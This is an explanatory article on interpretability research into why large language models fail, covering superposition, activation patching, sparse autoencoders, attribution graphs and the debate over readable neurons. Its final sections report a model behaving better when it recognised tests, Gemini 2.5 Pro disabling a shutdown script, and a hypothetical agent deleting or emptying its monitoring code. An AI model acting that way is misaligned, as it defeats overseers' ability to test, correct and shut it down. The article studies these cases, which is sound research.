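# Explaining the failures of very large neural networks: what interpretability methods deliver

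## What explaining a failure means for a very large network

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. It became a practical concern once companies began using networks with billions of parameters for medical questions, computer code and long unsupervised tasks, because these networks fail in ways that their makers did not plan and cannot identify from the design. When a conventional program crashes, a programmer can usually find the line responsible, work out why somebody wrote it and change it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do something comparable for a large neural network, partly because they disagree about what would count.

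### Parameters, layers and activations

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and they are learned in training, not set by hand. Training starts from random values, measures how far the network's output on an example is from the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network performs the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this training process but not the resulting capabilities, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities.

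A language model is a network whose task is to predict text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Most present language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the processing of a word can draw on the words before it. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

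$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has written to it. Since each layer only adds, the stream at the end equals the initial encoding of the text plus the sum of everything the layers wrote. That lets researchers ask how much of an answer came from, say, the attention part of layer 10, which would be much harder if every layer overwrote the one before.

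These intermediate values are the network's activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations for each input. The parameters are roughly like the code of a conventional program, and the activations like the values of its variables during a run.

A very large network has too many parameters and operations for a person to check one by one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model at 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) puts the requirement for GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion parameters, at about 1.5 terabytes. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* uses a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token.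 By that rule, the 70-billion-parameter model performs 140 billion operations for one token and 70 trillion for a 500-token answer. Mixture-of-experts models perform fewer because they send each token through only some of their parameters. A person reading one parameter per second would need about 2,200 years to read the 70-billion-parameter model's file, which has no comments or variable names to explain what the parameters do.

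People who have the model file can record every activation, rerun the failing input, change any number and watch the effect. Programmers often have less to work with when a server crashes. The difficulty is that the numbers do not correspond to ideas that people have names for. Barez and colleagues describe how a single neuron, one number in a layer, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so one can learn very little from its value.

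### Four questions inside "why did it fail?"

Take a small failure. Given the question whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, some language models answer 9.11. The ones that researchers have examined for this error are small and, by the standards of late 2026, old, which makes them cheap to take apart. Somebody who asks why the model got it wrong may want to know any of four things:

- which part of the input triggered the error;
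- which computation inside the network produced it;
- what in training put that computation there;
- what change would have prevented it.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to the input, to internal components and to training data as versions of one problem, because researchers use similar methods for all three, the simplest being to remove something and see what changes. These removals can require very different amounts of computation. Deleting a phrase from the prompt takes one more run of the model, whereas deleting a document from the training data takes a new training run, at about six operations per parameter per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model and, say, ten trillion tokens of text, that is about 300 billion times the computation needed to generate a hundred-token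 answer.

Only some prompt formats and some pairs of decimals trigger the error. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the question in three formats. The model was wrong in 95 to 100 percent of runs in two of them and right every time in the third. The main text lists a question-and-answer format as failing, but an appendix gives the same format as the working prompt, so the paper is better evidence that format matters than of which format causes the error. Comparing 8.7 with 8.12, or 3.4 with 3.25, caused no error in either of the two formats Sandoval tried for those pairs. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, report that language models compare two numbers in the same notation with 100 percent accuracy, which makes the 9.11 case look like an exception.

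There are several possible explanations of the internal computation. One comes from a model's own written reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B writes that the whole-number parts are equal and 11 is greater than 8, so 9.11 is larger than 9.8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11" based on how often strings occur together in text, regardless of place value. Both explanations suggest that the model mistakenly compares the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers. Neither fully explains Llama's behavior, because that rule would rank 8.12 above 8.7, which Llama did not do in Sandoval's tests.

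Another approach is to check whether the right answer was present in the network at all. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. Yuchi and colleagues used probes to study a related error, in comparisons across notations such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55 percent of these correctly, little better than chance, while a probe on its activations picked the larger number 95 percent of the time. For that error, the activations carry information about the right answer that does not reliably reach the output. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe cannot show whether the network uses this information. To find out, researchers need to intervene by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes. One such intervention, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift behaviour.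 Sandoval reports that another intervention, copying one layer's attention output from a working run into a failing run, repairs the 9.11 error, though the paper is inconsistent about how much of that layer the repair needs.

Explanations of how training produces the error are mostly guesswork. One hypothesis is that models learn it from software versions and numbered chapters, which put 9.11 after 9.8 and are probably common in training text, but the error has not been traced to them. Sandoval compares models before and after instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gemma-2B's error rate falls from 80 to 5 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rises from 95 to 100 percent. This would be a useful clue, but the paper also describes ten runs per model, and ten runs cannot yield an error rate of 95 percent.

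Preventing the error requires little explanation of it. A different prompt format avoids it for one question, and a code interpreter avoids it whenever the model uses one for the comparison. In the seven models Yuchi and colleagues studied, ordinary further training removed about four-fifths of the cross-notation errors, raising average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent. The training didn't require knowing where the errors came from. An engineer would hesitate to call anything these fixes change the root cause, which is the earliest factor whose change would have prevented the failure and others like it. None of these studies establishes a root cause for the 9.11 error.

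### Testing an explanation

The rule about digits after the point sounds right, which is why plausibility makes a poor test. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computed, and researchers check it by intervention. Suppose an explanation blames one component. They take that component's activation from a failing run, insert it into a working run, and measure how likely the wrong answer becomes. With $M$ for the probability of the wrong answer, a common score is

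$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{working}}}{M_{\text{failing}} - M_{\text{working}}}$$

If the wrong answer has probability 0.95 in the failing run and 0.05 in the working run, and the insertion raises its probability in the working run to 0.77, the score is 0.8. A score near zero would mean that the explanation identifies something that did not cause the failure. Barez and colleagues warn that the score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not strictly a proportion.

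Completeness is the proportion of the behaviour that the parts named in an explanation account for. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and according to Barez and colleagues it typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. That may be enough to describe how a model usually does something, but a failure that happens once in a thousand runs can fall entirely within the variance that the circuit doesn't account for.

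An explanation's predictive power is how much more often people who have it correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs than people who don't. Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of a mechanism as understanding only if it lets someone predict the network's behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. The digits-after-the-point rule does badly on this measure because it predicts an error on 8.12 that Llama does not make.

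An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A log of every activation is complete and accurate, but no one could predict anything from reading it. A fluent paragraph might help people predict the network's next hundred answers while misdescribing how the network produces them.

### Wrong answers, invented facts and harmful actions

A wrong answer such as 9.11 is among the easiest failures to explain, because the output is short and there is a known correct answer to compare it with. An invented fact, such as a reference to a court case that never took place, is harder. The investigator wants to know both where the case name came from and why the model gave a name at all instead of saying it had none.

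Harmful actions by agents are even harder to explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. In practice this means a language model that works over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent deletes a customer's database at step 180, the cause may be an ambiguous instruction at step 3 or a misleading tool output at step 90, and the command that deletes it may be a sensible response to everything before it. Most methods for finding circuits explain why the model produced one particular token. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as one of the open difficulties.

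Some failures have causes outside the model's parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. If the harness drops a safety instruction when a conversation grows long, a sound model can do damage, and searching its parameters will not reveal the fault. The software that serves a model to users also has bugs. Operators also reduce parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory, so two services may offer a model under the same name but compute slightly different numbers. An investigator who reruns a failure at full precision may therefore not reproduce it.

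Opinion is divided on how far the failures of very large networks can be explained. Some researchers hold that a failure has a mechanism inside the network, which they can trace with good enough tools, much as a programmer traces a crash. Others, who describe themselves as pragmatic, doubt that complete traces are necessary and diagnose failures from partial evidence, combining probes, reruns and a close reading of what the model wrote. Critics of post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the fact, reply that such accounts are too often unfaithful to rely on, and that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Some engineers would hold a neural network to the same standards as other software, with a precise specification, a reproducible fault, and a test or proof that the repair works.

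## The case for tracing failures to mechanisms inside the network

A programmer who has lost a program's source code can still work out what it does from the machine code. The work is slow, but every instruction is there, and the programmer can run the program as often as necessary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same for neural networks. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their work to turning compiled programs back into readable code in a 2021 passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). They hoped to explain existing safety problems this way and perhaps to anticipate new ones.

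Tracing a failure to a mechanism should be possible because a network produces its failures by the same kind of computation as its other outputs, so the cause lies somewhere among activations that researchers can record. A network has far too few parameters to memorise a separate response to every possible text, so training favours mechanisms that work on many inputs. The computation behind a failure should therefore consist mostly of parts that also operate when nothing goes wrong, and researchers can study those parts on thousands of ordinary inputs before they turn to the failing one. They can then test any claim about what the parts do by intervening on them.

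Supporters of this approach think that understanding the mechanism behind a failure is more useful than fixing one instance of it. Rewording a prompt corrects the answer to one question, but someone who knew why a model ranks 9.11 above 9.8 could work out which other comparisons it will get wrong and whether a proposed fix would miss some of them.

### Superposition

The main obstacle is that neurons, the obvious parts to study, often look meaningless. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, just after the nonlinear function. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

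Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean something in the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the name of a famous person. They proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. They also proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, which they called superposition.

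To see whether training would produce such an arrangement, they built a very small network. It compresses a list $x$ of $n$ features into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned constants. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the error

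$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Suppose a network represents three features with two numbers. Let $W$ give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart, and let $b$ be zero. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then $W^{\mathsf T}h$ is (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network recovers the features perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the network recovers 0.5 for each instead of 1.

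Whether the overlap helps therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose all three features matter equally and each has value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.1$, the overlapping arrangement has an expected error of about 0.017, compared with 0.09 for a network that gives two of the features a number each and always guesses the average for the third. At $p = 0.5$, the overlapping arrangement is worse, with an expected error of 0.56 compared with 0.25.

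Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in networks they trained to represent 20 features with five numbers. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by assigning pairs of features to opposite directions.

In the three-feature example, the first number in $h$ moves away from zero when any single feature is active, so it looks polysemantic. A value of −0.5 could mean that either feature 2 or feature 3 is present, and only the second number shows which. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a real network could in principle represent a great many features with little interference between them. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear which of their findings carry over from toy networks to real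 ones. But if superposition is common in real networks, researchers cannot identify features by reading neurons one at a time and need another method.

### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids the problem of naming things, because it can locate a computation without any account of what the numbers mean. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". The method works like this:

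1. Choose a second prompt that is as similar as possible but has a different answer. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the answer to Sacramento.
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and one position in the text, overwrite the activation with the stored one from the Oakland run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
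4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Sacramento", then repeat for every other layer and position.

Patching each layer at each token position takes 384 runs for a 32-layer model and a 12-token prompt, or 768 if the investigator patches attention and MLP outputs separately. The results show the layers and positions where the difference between Dallas and Oakland affects the output. To investigate a failure, the investigator would use one prompt on which the model fails and one on which it succeeds.

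On very large models, researchers often use an approximation. If $M$ is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the wrong answer, and $a$ is an activation, then patching changes $M$ by approximately

$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

A single backward pass, which training also uses, gives the derivatives for all activations. An investigator can therefore estimate the effect of every patch from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, then carry out the promising patches in full. The approximation is poor where the network's response to $a$ is strongly nonlinear.

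Patching an activation from a failing run into a working one tests whether that activation is enough to cause the failure, while patching in the other direction tests whether the working activation is enough to repair it. The two tests can disagree when a network has two routes to the same output, because blocking one route still lets the other produce that output.

Even a clean result only identifies a location in the network. Sandoval's repair of the 9.11 error, for example, does not show what information the failing run lacked.

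### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what activations represent, researchers need to undo the superposition. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a language model with a single layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

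$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. There are many more features than neurons, so without further constraint there would be countless ways to rebuild $x$. The loss therefore has a second term:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which favours solutions with a few strong features over those with hundreds of weak ones. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter, more readable list of features but a worse reconstruction.

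In the three-feature example, a sparse autoencoder with three dictionary entries should recover the three directions, since any other set of directions would need more activity to rebuild the same points. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active, then tests the label by turning the feature up or down and watching the output.

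The labels are appealing because they are easy to read, but they can mislead, because sparse autoencoders also find readable features in networks whose parameters are random. Simple probes have also matched sparse autoencoders on several practical tasks. Failures pose a further difficulty, because the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ contains whatever the dictionary missed, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is most likely to miss things that rarely occur.

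### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one place. To explain an answer, the investigator also needs to know how one state leads to the next. A transcoder approximates one such step by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in between.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In simplified form, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

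$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, f_k, \qquad f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the residual stream entering the MLP at layer $k$ and $f_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read from it. Putting these predictions in place of the real MLPs gives what they call a replacement model. Theirs had 30 million features and stood in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model.

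The replacement model is imperfect, so Lindsey and colleagues add a correction for each prompt. If the true MLP output is $y_\ell$, the error is

$$e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$$

and adding it back makes the replacement model reproduce the original's output on that prompt. Nobody can interpret these error terms, but their size indicates how much of the computation the features leave out. The replacement model also takes its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each other position, directly from the original. It uses them but does not explain them.

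When errors and attention patterns are held fixed, the features' effects on one another add up. The investigator can then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features, errors, input tokens and outputs, and each edge is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. Most edges contribute very little, so the software prunes them. A person then groups the remaining features that have similar meanings and labels the groups.

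For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a two-step path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contains a shortcut alongside that path. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged. Swapping the Texas features for California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". That swap would probably not have worked if the model had simply memorised the sentence.

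In another experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing them there changed the line's last word, but changing them at other positions had no effect. The output alone would not have shown when the model settled on the rhyme.

These interventions are not fully independent of the graphs, because in the technique that Lindsey and colleagues use, some measured effects on earlier features agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the model's final output, which do not have this problem.

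### Invented facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The same paper contains what is probably the best-known mechanistic explanation of a failure in a commercial language model. It addresses why the model, when it invents facts, answers at all instead of declining. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question, and features that respond to familiar people and things suppress that group.

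When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers basketball, because the familiar name activates the "known entity" features, which switch off the refusal. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Artificially activating the "known entity" features during the Batkin question made the model answer that he plays chess.

The failure arises when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a specific paper, so it produced a plausible title from the same field.

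This explanation is much better than "language models sometimes make things up". It predicts that the model should invent facts more often about moderately familiar names than about completely obscure ones. It also suggests a fix, making the suppression depend on whether the model can recall the particular fact. But it only partly explains where the invented answer comes from, and it describes only Haiku, a model that is now two years old. Other models may have no such default, or may invent facts through a different mechanism.

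Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The success rate matters more to someone who has to explain a particular accident than to researchers studying how models work, who can choose prompts on which the method succeeds.

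### The 9.11 error revisited

An earlier investigation worked directly with neurons instead of using a replacement model. In October 2024, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released an interface called Monitor. It identified the neurons that mattered most for a model's answer, labeled them with descriptions written by another AI model, and let users switch off groups of neurons. One demonstration examined the 9.11 error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Sandoval later studied.

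Some of the neurons that Monitor picked out had descriptions about the September 11 attacks, and others had descriptions about Bible verses. Both are plausibly related to the error, since the attacks are often written as 9/11 and verse 9:11 of a book comes after verse 9:8. When the Transluce researchers set these neurons to zero, the model gave the right answer.

The intervention is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the error, but weaker evidence for the proposed explanation of why they did. An ordering like that of Bible verses fails on 8.12 and 8.7, just as the rule about digits after the point does. An association with the date fits Sandoval's tests better, since it would single out 9.11. Sandoval's own repair changed attention rather than MLP neurons. The two findings are compatible, because attention could carry the information that these neurons respond to, but neither study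 connects them. Two interventions have succeeded on this small error in one small model, but there is still no complete account of it.

### Cammarata's argument that neurons were readable all along

Transluce's approach of reading neurons directly was unfashionable in 2024 because most researchers thought superposition ruled it out. Nick Cammarata had helped establish the case against readable neurons while at OpenAI, but on 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had been mistaken. He calls this view a working hypothesis. If he is right, dictionaries and replacement models are largely unnecessary.

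His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

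Earlier work rated neurons as much less interpretable. When Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, and a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. These numbers are not directly comparable with his new ones, because the models are different, the tools are better, and "one main job, with offshoots" is a generous standard. Cammarata says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and he asks readers not to rely on them too heavily.

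Much of the disagreement is about why one neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, the grouping is arbitrary, because the network assigns things that rarely occur together to the same neuron. Cammarata thinks that most apparent cases of polysemanticity come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's range extends step by step from one thing to a related one. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then later in training also "diy", and after that "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

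Almost any two concepts can be connected with enough intermediate steps, so this account needs evidence about the order in which a neuron acquired its responses. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop over training and the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Cammarata also thinks the classic evidence for superposition was misread. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the car feature was being stored there for later neurons to read back out. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. He now believes that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

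Cammarata's retraining experiments are more persuasive than either reinterpretation. InceptionV1 originally had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room caused polysemanticity, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts. Instead they covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many types of car. This tests the superposition account, though only on an image network, and which neurons count as "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement.

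### The companion paper and the replies

Cammarata's colleagues at the startup Goodfire later studied a mixture-of-experts language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. (Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.) Most neurons had either a single group of functions or one whose effects greatly outweighed those of the others.

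Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions had predictive power. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a description as vague as "something about law" would do well. In a harder test, they removed neurons and substituted values predicted from the descriptions. Where activations were high, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

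Two replies in late November qualified these results without rejecting them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how the results change with scale, using 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. With the permitted rise in loss held at 2.9 percent, the share of neurons that a model needs per token falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons an investigator has to deal with still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

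Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. On this view, each neuron may do one comprehensible thing, while the stream that carries information between layers packs many features into overlapping directions. Both sides could then be right about different parts of the network.

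Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports Nanda's view that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

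Nanda's position is consistent with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which his team had announced ten months earlier that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things. A mechanic could name nearly every part of an engine without being able to explain how it runs. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata also concedes that others have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

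Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a commercial stake in the outcome because it sells an interpretability product called Silico. It also publishes research, such as *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), on detecting when a model cheats to raise its score. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This does not make the results wrong. The models are open, and inneratom-ai has already applied one of the tests to other models. But Cammarata's estimates depend heavily on judgements about what counts as one job, and it would be better if people without a stake made some of them.

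### What readable neurons would give an investigator

Suppose Cammarata is right, and an assistant built on an open model has recommended a dangerous dose of a drug to an adult. An investigator could rank the neurons by their contribution to the token that gave the dose, read their descriptions, and perhaps notice that a neuron for veterinary medicine was active. Switching that neuron off and rerunning the prompt would show whether it affected the recommended dose. Transluce worked this way in 2024, but the investigator would have better descriptions and could test them by experiment.

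The investigator would also be studying the model itself, so there would be no need to train a replacement model with millions of features, and no error terms that might contain the cause of the failure. This would save considerable work for anyone investigating a model that a company had retrained the week before.

There would still be a daunting amount of material. The 7.8 percent of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept amounts to 320 per layer for each token. In a model with 40 layers, that makes 12,800 neurons per token and 6.4 million activations for a 500-token answer. An investigator would need software to select the relevant ones, and that selection can introduce a wrong explanation. Descriptions of neurons can also mislead. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions, when it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had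 missed this because it used only the preceding text.

A small average rise in loss is also less reassuring about failures than about ordinary behaviour. If a model's loss is 2, a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058 per token. Removing the weak activations could produce that average by leaving 99 tokens in 100 unaffected and making the correct continuation of the hundredth about 330 times less likely. Failures are rare, and some may be caused by the weak activations that an investigator would discard. testingthewaters points out that the field originally aimed partly to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, and descriptions that work on a large collection of normal text may not work there.

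Neurons belong to the MLPs, so a list of them leaves out what attention does. If the assistant took a dose from the wrong patient's record, the neurons might all be working normally on the wrong information. Finding the fault would then require tracing where the information came from, by patching attention or using a similar method. And if a neuron did link veterinary doses to adult patients, its description would not show which training documents had produced the link, or whether retraining without them would have prevented it.

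## The case for diagnosis from partial evidence

Programmers routinely fix crashes in programs they do not fully understand. They find an input that triggers the crash, guess at the cause, change one thing and see whether the crash goes away. How much they need to know depends on the decision. If the choice is between restoring last week's version and adding memory, one well-chosen test may be enough. Researchers who take the pragmatic view of interpretability think that, for neural networks too, an investigator needs a diagnosis good enough to choose the remedy, and can often reach one without knowing which neurons or circuits produced the failure.

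### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved to this view during 2025 and explained why that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Progress in reverse-engineering, including the team's own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still failed to capture a significant part of the activations, with no sign of improvement. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable part of them, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The failures that most needed explaining now occurred in large models doing long tasks with many tool calls, where most existing techniques work poorly.

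The team also concluded that it had measured its progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but had learned little about whether they could make any activation readable. It now wants researchers to try the simplest methods first and to test their work on tasks with a checkable result, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

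One of its examples comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. They understood little about what was happening inside Sonnet, but they had learned enough to know that the zero was not reassuring. The DeepMind team acknowledges that subtracting a direction can have side effects, so the steering itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour.

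The team did not need access to activations to explain the failure in its own example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a command line and had been warned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

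The DeepMind team describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would judge it by results on practical tasks. But according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of reverse-engineering is probably dead.

### Why the remedy depends on the diagnosis

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) applies similar reasoning to model forensics, the investigation of why a model misbehaved. Its main example is an agent that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the agent was trying to make the system faster and did not realise the deletion was harmful, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, perhaps by emptying the file instead of deleting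 it. The company would then need stronger protection, such as monitoring strict enough to make the agent less useful.

The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent. "Knew" is an awkward word for a neural network, but the post treats motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts, so investigators can test for them without first settling how the network represents them.

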